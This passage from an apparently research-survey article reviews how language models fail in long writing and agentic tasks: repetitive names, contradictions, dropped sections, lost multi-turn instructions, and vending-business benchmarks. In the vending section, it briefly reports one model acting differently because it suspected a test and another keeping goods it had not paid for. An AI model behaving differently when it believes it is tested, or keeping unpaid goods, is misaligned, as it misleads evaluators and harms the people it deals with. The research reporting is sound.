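
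But a model that writes for thousands of separate users cannot see what it has told the others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, addressed this for characters' names, using 44,782 stories from 20 models. Banning the most overused names did not work well, because the models settled on new favourites and more often invented names that no real person has. The researchers' own method has the model write a story with blanks for the names and then suggest five sets of names with probabilities. A program keeps count of the names in earlier stories and chooses set i with probability

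P(i) ∝ pᵢ × e^(−λsᵢ),

where pᵢ is the model's stated probability, sᵢ measures how overused the names are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set has a probability of 0.5 and an overuse score of 0.2, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a score of zero. With λ = 20, the program picks the fresher set 92% of the time when these are the only two. The formula has the same form as the one for post-training, but here the reward favours unfamiliar choices.

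The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from the blanks and the list of suggestions, which alone reduced repetition by 89%. The method changes only the names, so many stories could still be about a keeper in a lighthouse.

### Fine-tuning on other writers' text

Training a model further on the writing it should resemble can restore variety more generally. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent answers match, C = Σ p², where p is the probability of each answer. If people split evenly between two answers to a survey question, this chance is 0.5. If a model gives one of those answers 90% of the time, the chance is 0.82, which is 1.64 times as high. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's.

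Before fine-tuning, three of four small models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 on three large opinion surveys. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 real answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller amounts of data sometimes moved a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5 2B started close to it, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, and recovered only with more data. On programming problems, the two Qwen models initially wrote more varied programs than people did, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

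This fine-tuning used the ordinary next-token loss, so the loss of variety is not an unavoidable result of that objective. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that

|C_model − C_people| ≤ √D,

where D is the model's excess prediction loss on a whole answer, in nats. With an excess of 0.01 nats, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for long texts, because the excess adds up over the tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, a 1,000-token essay has a total excess of 1 nat, and the formula then allows any difference at all.

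Fine-tuning can also remove stock phrasing from literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing made blind comparisons of passages by expert writers and AI. They preferred the human passages when ChatGPT was only prompted, but preferred the AI passages after ChatGPT was fine-tuned on one author's complete works. The table gives the odds ratios after fine-tuning, with values above 1 favouring the AI.

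| Readers | Faithfulness to the author's style | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| College-educated general readers | 16.65 | 5.42 |

An analysis of the readers' choices attributed the reversal to the loss of typical AI habits, such as frequent clichés. The result shows that a model can write well in styles other than the usual assistant one. But fine-tuning on a single author replaces one uniform style with another, since every user of that model would receive imitations of the same writer.

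## Contradictions and lost threads in long texts and conversations

A long text can be well written in every sentence and still contradict itself. Suppose someone asks a model for a four-chapter mystery in which a guest steals a watch during a dinner party, and the model starts writing without having chosen the thief. The table shows how the story might go wrong.

| Chapter | New text | Why it seems a natural continuation |
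|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six guests sit down to dinner at eight. The watch is upstairs. | Mysteries often open by gathering the suspects. |
| 2 | At ten the watch is missing. Clara says she never left the table. | Suspects usually deny everything. |
| 3 | The host remembers talking to Clara the whole time. | Witnesses often confirm an alibi. |
| 4 | Clara confesses that she took the watch at nine. | The culprit is often the least likely guest. |

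Chapter 4 contradicts chapter 3. An author who had chosen Clara as the thief from the start would have sent her out of the room for a few minutes, and one who noticed the contradiction later could revise chapter 3. A model that writes the story in one pass can only add to it. It could still make the story consistent by choosing another thief or making the host a liar, but only if it takes the alibi into account.

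The model may have contradicted itself because it had no plan, because it failed to use chapter 3 when it wrote chapter 4, or because it settled a detail that it could have left open. Next-token prediction doesn't make any of these mistakes unavoidable, since a perfect predictor of well-made mysteries would not give Clara an alibi that spoils the ending.

### Contradictions in long stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, counted such clashes with a test called ConStory-Bench. It has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a plot idea, while others supply an opening, an outline, or a fixed beginning and ending. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for conflicting passages and had to quote both. It sorted the conflicts into 19 types in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the invented world, factual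 details, and narration and style. In one story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

| Model | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.54 | 6,237 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 |

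GPT-4o averaged as few contradictions per story as GPT-5, but its stories were only a seventh as long. Overall, contradictions were most common in factual details and timelines.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. In 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions, o4-mini found 55% of them, while two professional writers found 17%. But about 12% of o4-mini's reports matched no planted contradiction. There were roughly 0.36 of these unmatched reports per story, about as many as the total it reported per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real contradictions.

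The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to story length. A story twice as long has about four times as many pairs of passages that could conflict, so the risk for each pair must fall as the story grows.

Contradictions also came earlier than chance would predict. If any two passages were equally likely to clash, the later one would come two thirds of the way through the story on average. Li and colleagues found that contradictions gathered between 40% and 60% of the way through. The averages for five of the seven types were slightly earlier, between 34% and 41%. Perhaps stories introduce most of their facts in the first half, or perhaps o4-mini misses more contradictions near the end of long stories. Contradictions about places came an average of 31% of the story's length after the original fact. The gap for slips in narrative perspective was under 5%, so a failure to use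 distant text is unlikely to explain them.

In two Qwen3 models, the passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole, meaning that the models were less certain about the next token there. Li and colleagues suggest that software could check the text when entropy rises. However, sentences that introduce names, dates and numbers are harder to predict even without a contradiction, and they contain most of the details that can clash. Uncertainty may therefore accompany the errors without causing them.

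Errors of narration and style were almost uncorrelated with the other categories, which is some evidence that drift in voice has separate causes.

### Plot holes in summaries and retellings

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, compared model-written stories with human originals. They looked for continuity errors, which they define formally. If F is the set of statements in a story, a statement φ is a continuity error when

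F without φ implies not-φ.

In the mystery, Clara's confession is such an error, because the rest of the story implies that she was at the table at nine.

Their detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they called a second time to verify each error it reported. On a test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered stories, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 76% for students of English. The researchers then ran it on two sets of fairy tales, one that models had summarized and one that they had retold in a modern setting. In the first set, it reported errors in 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the models' summaries. In the second, it reported errors in 14% of the originals and 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model.

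In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon was still asleep when he chased the prince. The rest of the summary was accurate, but the chase depended on the missing event. The retellings had a different problem. Characters in a fairy tale can accept a horse that talks to its owner, but in a modern setting someone should react.

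The detector also flagged human tales, so it either makes many false reports or counts harmless lapses. The increase is therefore more informative than the absolute rates. The detector may also have flagged some originals less often because they were in its training text. The dragon example, at least, is a clear error whether or not the detector flags it.

Finding a plot hole can be as hard as avoiding one, because the number of sentence pairs to compare grows with the square of the text's length. In a test on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, models had to say whether there was an error and where. The best model scored 0.53 out of 1, while always answering "no error" would have scored 0.51. Asking a model of that generation to reread its own draft was therefore not a reliable way to catch plot holes.

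### Sections that never arrive

A long text can also fail because parts of it are missing. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts with 5 to 500 numbered sections and repeated each request five times. About half the attempts failed with up to 50 sections, and every model failed with more than 50. Some stopped early, for example after 10 of 40 sections, and ended with a remark about hoping the sections were helpful. Others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last.

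When asked for a 100-section story of about 20,000 words, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an average of 21 sections and GPT-4o mini an average of seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections, totaling 176 words. These are all older models, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading models perform now.

The researchers also recorded how much attention two small Qwen models gave to the instructions while writing. Attention rose briefly at the start of each section. In one model, it fell to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In the other, attention spiked unusually high just before the model skipped ahead. This is only a correlation, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and a shortage of long answers in the training data could also be responsible.

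Their remedy works during decoding, without changing the network. It blocks the token that ends the text until the last section has begun, blocks closing remarks, and makes the next section's title much more probable once the current section is long enough. With this method, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 15,651 words instead of 445, and an AI judge rated the longer stories as highly as the short ones. The network was evidently able to write longer stories but had been stopping early. However, the method does nothing to keep later chapters consistent with earlier ones.

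### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, the request may be incomplete at first. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into short messages, which another model sent while playing the user. The instructions came from six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting one at a time.

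The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came complete. Models kept 95% of their performance when the same pieces came in a single list, so the rewording did not cause the drop. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instruction across two messages was enough to lower performance. The 39% figure may understate the difficulty, because on most tasks a conversation counted as a success if any attempt was right.

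Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100, to see whether the models had lost ability or consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile score, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. A model that scores 100 in six runs and 0 in the other four has an average of 60, an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that scores 60 every time has the same average, but its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is zero. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could still do most of the tasks but did them much less consistently.

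Random sampling explains only part of this. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with complete instructions but about 30 with split ones, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Commercial models don't always give the same output at this setting, and one different token in an early reply can change everything that follows.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document about as well when each message added two sentences as when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

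### Answers given too early

A model that answers before it has the whole request must guess the rest. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to make a supply of snowballs, and only later mentions that some melt as he works. A model that answers before the user mentions that may say three hours, when the correct answer is five. On programming and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth.

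The early attempt stays in the input and can mislead the model, much as its own errors do in self-conditioning. Later attempts also tended to build on earlier ones instead of starting over. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more guesses.

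The comparison by timing does not prove that early answers caused the failures, because models may answer some kinds of problem sooner. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled the timing and included some newer models. They revealed medical cases piece by piece and asked for a diagnosis either at the beginning or only at the end. Models that received the question first could revise their answers and were instructed to wait until they had enough information, but they gave over 55% of their first answers within two turns. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on 600 of the cases.

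| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Med42 70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 |

Med42, a model specialised in medicine, was 11 points more accurate when it could not answer early. The facts and their order were the same either way, so this is good evidence that answering too soon lowers accuracy. GPT-5 mini also answered too early but corrected itself by the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, never gave a final answer in 22% of the cases when the question came first, so its score of 93.2% must exclude them.

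These results suggest that newer models recover better than the 2025 ones. However, the studies are not directly comparable, because switching from one listed diagnosis to another is much easier than rewriting a program built on a wrong assumption.

### Agents that run a business for months

An agent that runs a business may have to stay consistent over thousands of steps. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Every model, including the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had some runs that collapsed. A collapse typically began when the agent misunderstood its situation, for instance by wrongly believing that an order had arrived. The agent then got stuck in irrelevant loops or gave up. The models usually stalled well after their memory was full, so filling the memory was not the direct cause. Continuing to act on a false belief explains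 the collapses better.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. Its score is its final bank balance. Some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The table combines the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, both from September 2026.

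| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of error of about $1,100 over five runs. A single early collapse would have made that margin several times larger, so the best models probably no longer collapse as those of early 2025 did. They still earn far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure repeated in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

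Much of the remaining gap may have little to do with coherence. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th because it suspected a test. It bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. This policy was consistent but bad for profit. Misconduct can also raise the balance, since GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

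Several research groups have since built similar tests. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates an online store for 365 days. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) makes its suppliers' economics reproducible, unlike the vending tests, where another language model writes the suppliers' replies and no two runs are alike. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that such tests differ from ordinary long tasks because costs accrue and the market changes whether or not the agent acts. Losing the thread therefore hurts an agent's results every day.

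Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* uses real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing. Three days is too short to test coherence over months, and many new businesses run by people would also lose money in that time.

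### What restated instructions, notes and outlines repair

If models fail in conversations because they overlook earlier messages, repeating those messages should help. Laban and colleagues tried this on four of their tasks.

| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
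| One piece per message, all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating all the requirements at the end recovered about half of the score GPT-4o had lost. It still scored 14 points lower than with the single list, although it had the same information and more attempts. The remaining difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, so overlooked instructions and early commitments both seem to matter. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model collect all their requirements into one message and paste it into a new conversation, which also removes the old attempts.

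There is also direct evidence that models neglect the middle of a conversation. When models summarized documents sent over eight messages, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last message and only 8% each to those from the second and third. Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, blame the lack of any signal about which messages matter. Their method scores each message for relevance and shows the model the whole labelled history before its final answer. It improved average performance for all three models on all three tasks. But in their worked example, the method labelled the question itself and one necessary fact "uncertain", and a message's position affected its score more than its meaning did. The benefit may therefore come largely from repeating the history.

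Training can also remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until the last message and then answer as if they had received the whole request at once. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The architecture and the first stage of training were unchanged, so they did not make all of the original loss unavoidable.

Correct notes help, as the reminders did in Serval's counting test. But an agent that keeps its own notes can record that an order has arrived when it has not, and then consult the false note for weeks.

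The evidence for outlines is weaker. In ConStory-Bench, most models contradicted themselves less often when the prompt supplied an outline, an opening or a fixed ending than when it gave a bare idea, but those prompts also differed in other ways. Two systems that write in several stages, DOME (which updates an outline as it writes) and SuperWriter, had 1.03 and 0.67 contradictions per 10,000 words, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in one pass. Differences between the underlying models could hide a benefit, so a fair test would run the same model with and without an outline.

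An outline also has to contain the right details. An outline that identifies Clara as the thief settles the ending of the mystery, but chapter 3 could still give her an alibi unless the outline also includes when she leaves the table.

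## How the failures are classified and measured

Some researchers mark the faulty words in a single text, while others compare many answers to one question, or whole collections of writing. Each method tends to miss failures that only another would reveal. For example, an editor can catch Clara's impossible alibi by comparing two chapters of the mystery, but has to read many stories to notice that a model keeps writing about lighthouses.

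### Three classifications and one flawed passage

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarecrow, a scheme for marking errors in short passages. Trained crowd workers read the first sentence of a news article and a paragraph that continued it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the paragraph. They highlighted the smallest faulty stretch, gave it one of ten labels, rated its severity and explained what was wrong. Five labels concern language: grammar, departure from the prompt, redundancy, self-contradiction and incoherence. Three concern facts: bad mathematics, violations of common sense, and statements the reader knows to be false. The other two, "technical jargon" and "needs Google", mark places where a reader needs outside help, which may not be errors.

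In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI writing. They sorted the definitions into three themes. Information utility covers density and relevance. Information quality covers factual accuracy and bias. Style quality covers structure (including repetition), coherence and tone.

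The survey by Song and colleagues sorts studies by the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. The reasoning can be informal judgement, formal reasoning such as logic and mathematics, or reasoning about the physical world. Fundamental failures affect many tasks and come from the model's design or training, while limitations are specific to one area of application. Robustness problems appear when a small change to a question changes the answer.

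The following invented news item contains three faults.

> The council closed the Mill Street pool on Monday. Pools that lose money have few swimmers, and Mill Street had few swimmers, so it was losing money. The closure marks a pivotal moment in the rich tapestry of town life. On Tuesday evenings the pool will stay open until nine.

The argument is invalid because a pool with few swimmers could still make money by charging them enough. The table gives one reasonable way to label each fault.

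| Fault | Scarecrow | Slop taxonomy | Song and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument about losing money | Common sense, which includes basic reasoning | Coherence, loosely | Formal reasoning, kind of failure unknown |
| The "rich tapestry" sentence | No suitable label | Density and tone | Outside its subject |
| The late opening on Tuesdays | Self-contradiction | Coherence, loosely | A reasoning failure of unknown kind |

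Neither scheme for marking text has a label for an invalid inference, so under both the argument would share a category with quite different faults. The survey has a category for it, but one news item isn't enough to tell whether the failure is fundamental or a matter of robustness. Finding out would require rewording the request, asking about other pools and checking whether the bad argument recurs.

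### How far readers agree

Ten workers marked each paragraph in the Scarecrow study. Dou and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They also counted how many of the words labeled by at least one worker got the same label from a second worker.

| Label | α | Words that a second worker also marked |
|---|---|---|
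| Departure from the prompt | 0.71 | 61% |
| Incoherence | 0.73 | 49% |
| Redundancy | 0.88 | 38% |
| Self-contradiction | 0.87 | 26% |
| Known to be false | 0.98 | 12% |

The two measures rank the labels in nearly opposite orders. Dou and colleagues warn that α can be deceptively high for rare errors, because the workers agree about all the words they left unmarked. The second column is more useful for judging whether readers notice the same faults. They mostly didn't notice the same contradictions. A single worker's marks covered only 9% of the words that the other nine marked as contradictory, although the paragraphs were at most 145 tokens long. Most of the errors that workers marked were real, so the remedy is to pool several readers' marks.

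The count of one type of error can also depend on how common another type is. The smallest of the models tested, all from 2019 and 2020, contradicted itself less than most. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was too incoherent to contain clear claims that could conflict. The decoding method also had a large effect on error counts. With greedy decoding, GPT-3 produced more errors than the much smaller GPT-2 XL, but with a penalty for repeating words, its text had about as few marked errors as human text.

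In the slop study, three professional copy-editors marked problems in news articles and short answers to search queries. They largely agreed about where the problems were, with between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapping with another's. But their agreement on whether a text was slop was close to chance. Cohen's κ, another measure on which 0 means chance, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Agreement on individual labels, using a measure less distorted by rare labels, was 0.75 for factual accuracy, 0.51 for coherence, 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure.

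Texts with more highlighted problems were more likely to be judged slop overall. But the editors made that judgment as a first impression, before they marked any problems, and each may have had a different threshold. The problems associated with it also depended on the purpose of the text. They were irrelevance, padding and tone in news articles, and factual errors and poor structure in short answers. Evaluators will therefore get more consistent results by asking readers where a text has problems than by asking whether it is slop.

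### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Readers who mark a single text cannot tell whether the model would make the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking the same question many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. In the table, the right answer is 0.

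| The model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Three quarters 2, one quarter −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

All three models are equally wrong by the usual measure, but one makes the same mistake every time and another has no consistent tendency. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. It doesn't measure whether the parts of one text agree, so a model could write 30 coherent essays and still score high because they reach 30 different wrong conclusions.

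For multiple-choice questions, the model's answer is a set of probabilities, so instead of squared distance the researchers measured the extra prediction loss from using one set of probabilities in place of another. For programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question.

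In every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half of the answers than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Yet when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share fell slightly for all but Claude Sonnet 4. Length itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and an unusually long answer may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has become less coherent.

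Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error that came from variance. On easy questions, the share was smaller for larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers used teacher forcing to train small transformers to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. When the transformers then worked from their own predictions, bias and variance both fell with size, but bias fell faster. This result resembles exposure bias, but the experiment didn't compare teacher forcing with any other training objective.

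Separating bias from variance also shows when repeated attempts will help. Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers but does not change the bias. With three answers, the model in the middle row would have a variance of 1 instead of 3, and its error would fall from 4 to 2. Averaging would not help the model that always answers 2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with up to 32 answers from o4-mini, but averaging cannot correct an action that an agent has already taken and cannot undo, such as sending an email.

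The method needs a known right answer because bias is measured as distance from that answer. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. Using the same measure for creative writing would mean counting desirable variety as error, because good stories about the sea should differ from one another.

### The dispute over the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected to the word "incoherence", which the study's original version used without qualification. If a model's bias is one in a million and its variance one in a thousand, nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong. In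 the discussion below the essay, one of the study's authors conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the study's revised version uses the term "error-incoherence".

RobertM also argued that the results on size tend to go against the paper's emphasis. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the share of error due to variance fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. These were a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence, and the function-minimising experiment. Neither provides much evidence about language models answering questions, where the effect of size was mixed. Sohl-Dickstein also called the link between incoherence and task length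 extremely robust, and the evidence for that claim is stronger.

The cause of that link is less certain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing answers to the same question does not rule this out. The cause matters for explaining the errors, but not for a user who only wants to know whether asking again is worthwhile.

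### Signs of failure in the token probabilities

Taking 30 samples takes a lot of compute, and the probabilities behind a single answer might already indicate that it is wrong. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) proposed that wrong answers arise in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early and continues with confidence. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and its uncertainty grows until the end of the answer.

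To distinguish early commitment from persistent uncertainty, Thoria and colleagues computed measures such as entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens over the first 128 tokens of a chain of thought, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. A simple classifier used the measures from each stretch to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The whole chain should predict failure best if uncertainty persists, but some opening stretch should predict it better if commitment happens early, because the later tokens only add noise.

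They tested 23 combinations of a model and a set of problems in mathematics, science or programming. Fourteen showed the pattern of committed failure and nine that of persistent uncertainty. The predictions held in 20 of the 23, but 14 of those successes were guaranteed, because a combination counted as committed only if an opening stretch had already beaten the whole chain, as predicted. Of the other nine, six went the predicted way, and coin flips would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The advantage of the best opening stretch was also small, averaging 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and picking the best of several stretches inflates it. The labels describe a model's results on a whole set of problems, so they do not show how any particular answer went wrong.

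The theory predicts that a model that commits early should give the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. Agreement between its answers would then be falsely reassuring, and token probabilities should add the most to predicting failure. Thoria and colleagues tested three models on graduate-level science questions, with 15 answers to each. In all three, agreement predicted failure much better than token probabilities did, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42. Adding token probabilities improved the prediction by 0.026 for the model with committed failures, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two with persistent uncertainty. The theory predicts the opposite order, but the differences are too small to be conclusive. For now, comparing answers is the better method when a user can generate several, and token probabilities are a useful supplement that takes little extra compute.

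### MAUVE and whole collections of text

MAUVE, the measure that caught gibberish with a human-like perplexity, compares a model's whole output with human writing. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, distinguish two errors it should detect: the model may write things people would not, or it may fail to write things people do. The usual method turns each text into a vector and sorts the vectors into groups. It then compares the share of human texts in each group, P, with the share of model texts, Q, by measuring how far each is from a blend of the two:

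R = λP + (1 − λ)Q.

Suppose half of human stories are comedies and half are tragedies, while a model writes only comedies. When λ is one half, the blend is three quarters comedies. The distance to the blend is ln(1 ÷ 0.75), or 0.29 nats, from the model's distribution Q and 0.14 nats from the human distribution P. Both distances would be zero if the model wrote tragedies as often as people do. MAUVE repeats this for every value of λ and combines the results into one score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

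MAUVE can therefore detect style narrowing, and Pillutla and colleagues found that its scores correlate with human judgements of quality. But it cannot identify individual faulty texts. If the drug report lost its "not", it would probably stay in the same group, and the score would hardly change. The score also depends on the program that makes the vectors. Most language models work well, but simpler methods based on matching strings of characters failed to reproduce known differences in quality.

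### SlopBench and countable habits

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, counted habits that a reader can check by hand. They collected up to ten answers from each of 18 models to 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount, and scored four things: excess length, repeated openings, paragraphs of uniform length, and stock constructions. For openings, they took the share p of a model's N answers that began with the same five words, and corrected for the fact that even ten different openings give a share of one tenth:

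score = 100 × (p − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N).

If seven of ten emails begin identically, the score is 67. Mistral Large averaged 91 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 25, a far wider spread than on any other habit.

Combining the four scores into a ranking worked less well. Kimi K2.6 came out best and Mistral Large worst, but when Roongta and colleagues randomly reweighted the scores 500 times, the full order changed every time. A few odd answers could also distort a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were usually well within the requested length, but it had the worst score for length because three replies exceeded 2,000 words when the request was for at most 70.

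Three outside checks failed to confirm the ranking. Website visitors' votes had almost no correlation with it, but there were too few votes to rule out a moderate one. A commercial AI detector rated all 18 texts it received as certainly machine-written, so it could not rank them. The vocabulary check gave the opposite of the expected result, with every model using more varied words than the human emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages chosen for comparison. This does not contradict the finding that recent models use a narrower range of word types than *New York Times* journalists, who are a more demanding standard.

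Roongta and colleagues deliberately left reasoning, truth and coherence out of the benchmark, so a model could get a perfect score with ten freshly worded emails even if each one contradicted itself.

### Language models as judges

A model that reads the text could in principle detect faults that counting can't. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the same guide as their editors and asked which texts were slop. The models labeled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while people labeled about 35%, and the models agreed with the editors no better than chance. But the editors hardly agreed with each other on this question either, so it isn't a fair test of a model as a judge.

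Locating the problems is a better test, because the editors mostly agreed on where they were. When GPT-5 looked for one kind of fault at a time, only 16% of the text it highlighted had also been highlighted by the editors, and it found 3% of what they had highlighted. At the level of whole articles, its flags were no more accurate than random ones. It flagged about as many articles as the editors did, and about four fifths of its flags were right, but the editors had found faults in roughly four fifths of all the articles. A small Qwen model trained on the editors' marks was better at finding slop in general than GPT-5 without that training. About 30% of the text it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it found about 30% of what they had highlighted, so part of the difficulty is learning what editors object to.

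Judges do better when a fault has a definite test. In long stories, o4-mini found three times as many planted contradictions as professional writers did. To confirm a contradiction, a judge needs only two passages that cannot both be true, and it can quote them for a person to check. Padding is harder to judge because it depends on what the reader already knows and wants. Even with a definite test, judges can all miss the same error, as when every vote went to an olympiad proof with a false assumption.

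### Which check catches which failure

For each failure, the table lists the text a checker needs and a test that can expose it. The third column matters because asking the model again helps only if the failure does not recur.

| Failure | Text needed to see it | Does it recur across samples? | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step in an argument | The step and its premises | Sometimes, if the model settles on a wrong path | Step-by-step review, or a formal proof checker |
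| Stated reason that is not the real one | Answers to several versions of a prompt | While the hidden influence remains | Adding or removing a hint |
| Pull towards a familiar answer | The request and the answer | Often | Altered versions of famous puzzles |
| Flaws copied from the prompt | The prompt and the output | More often than with a clean prompt | The same task with clean and flawed material |
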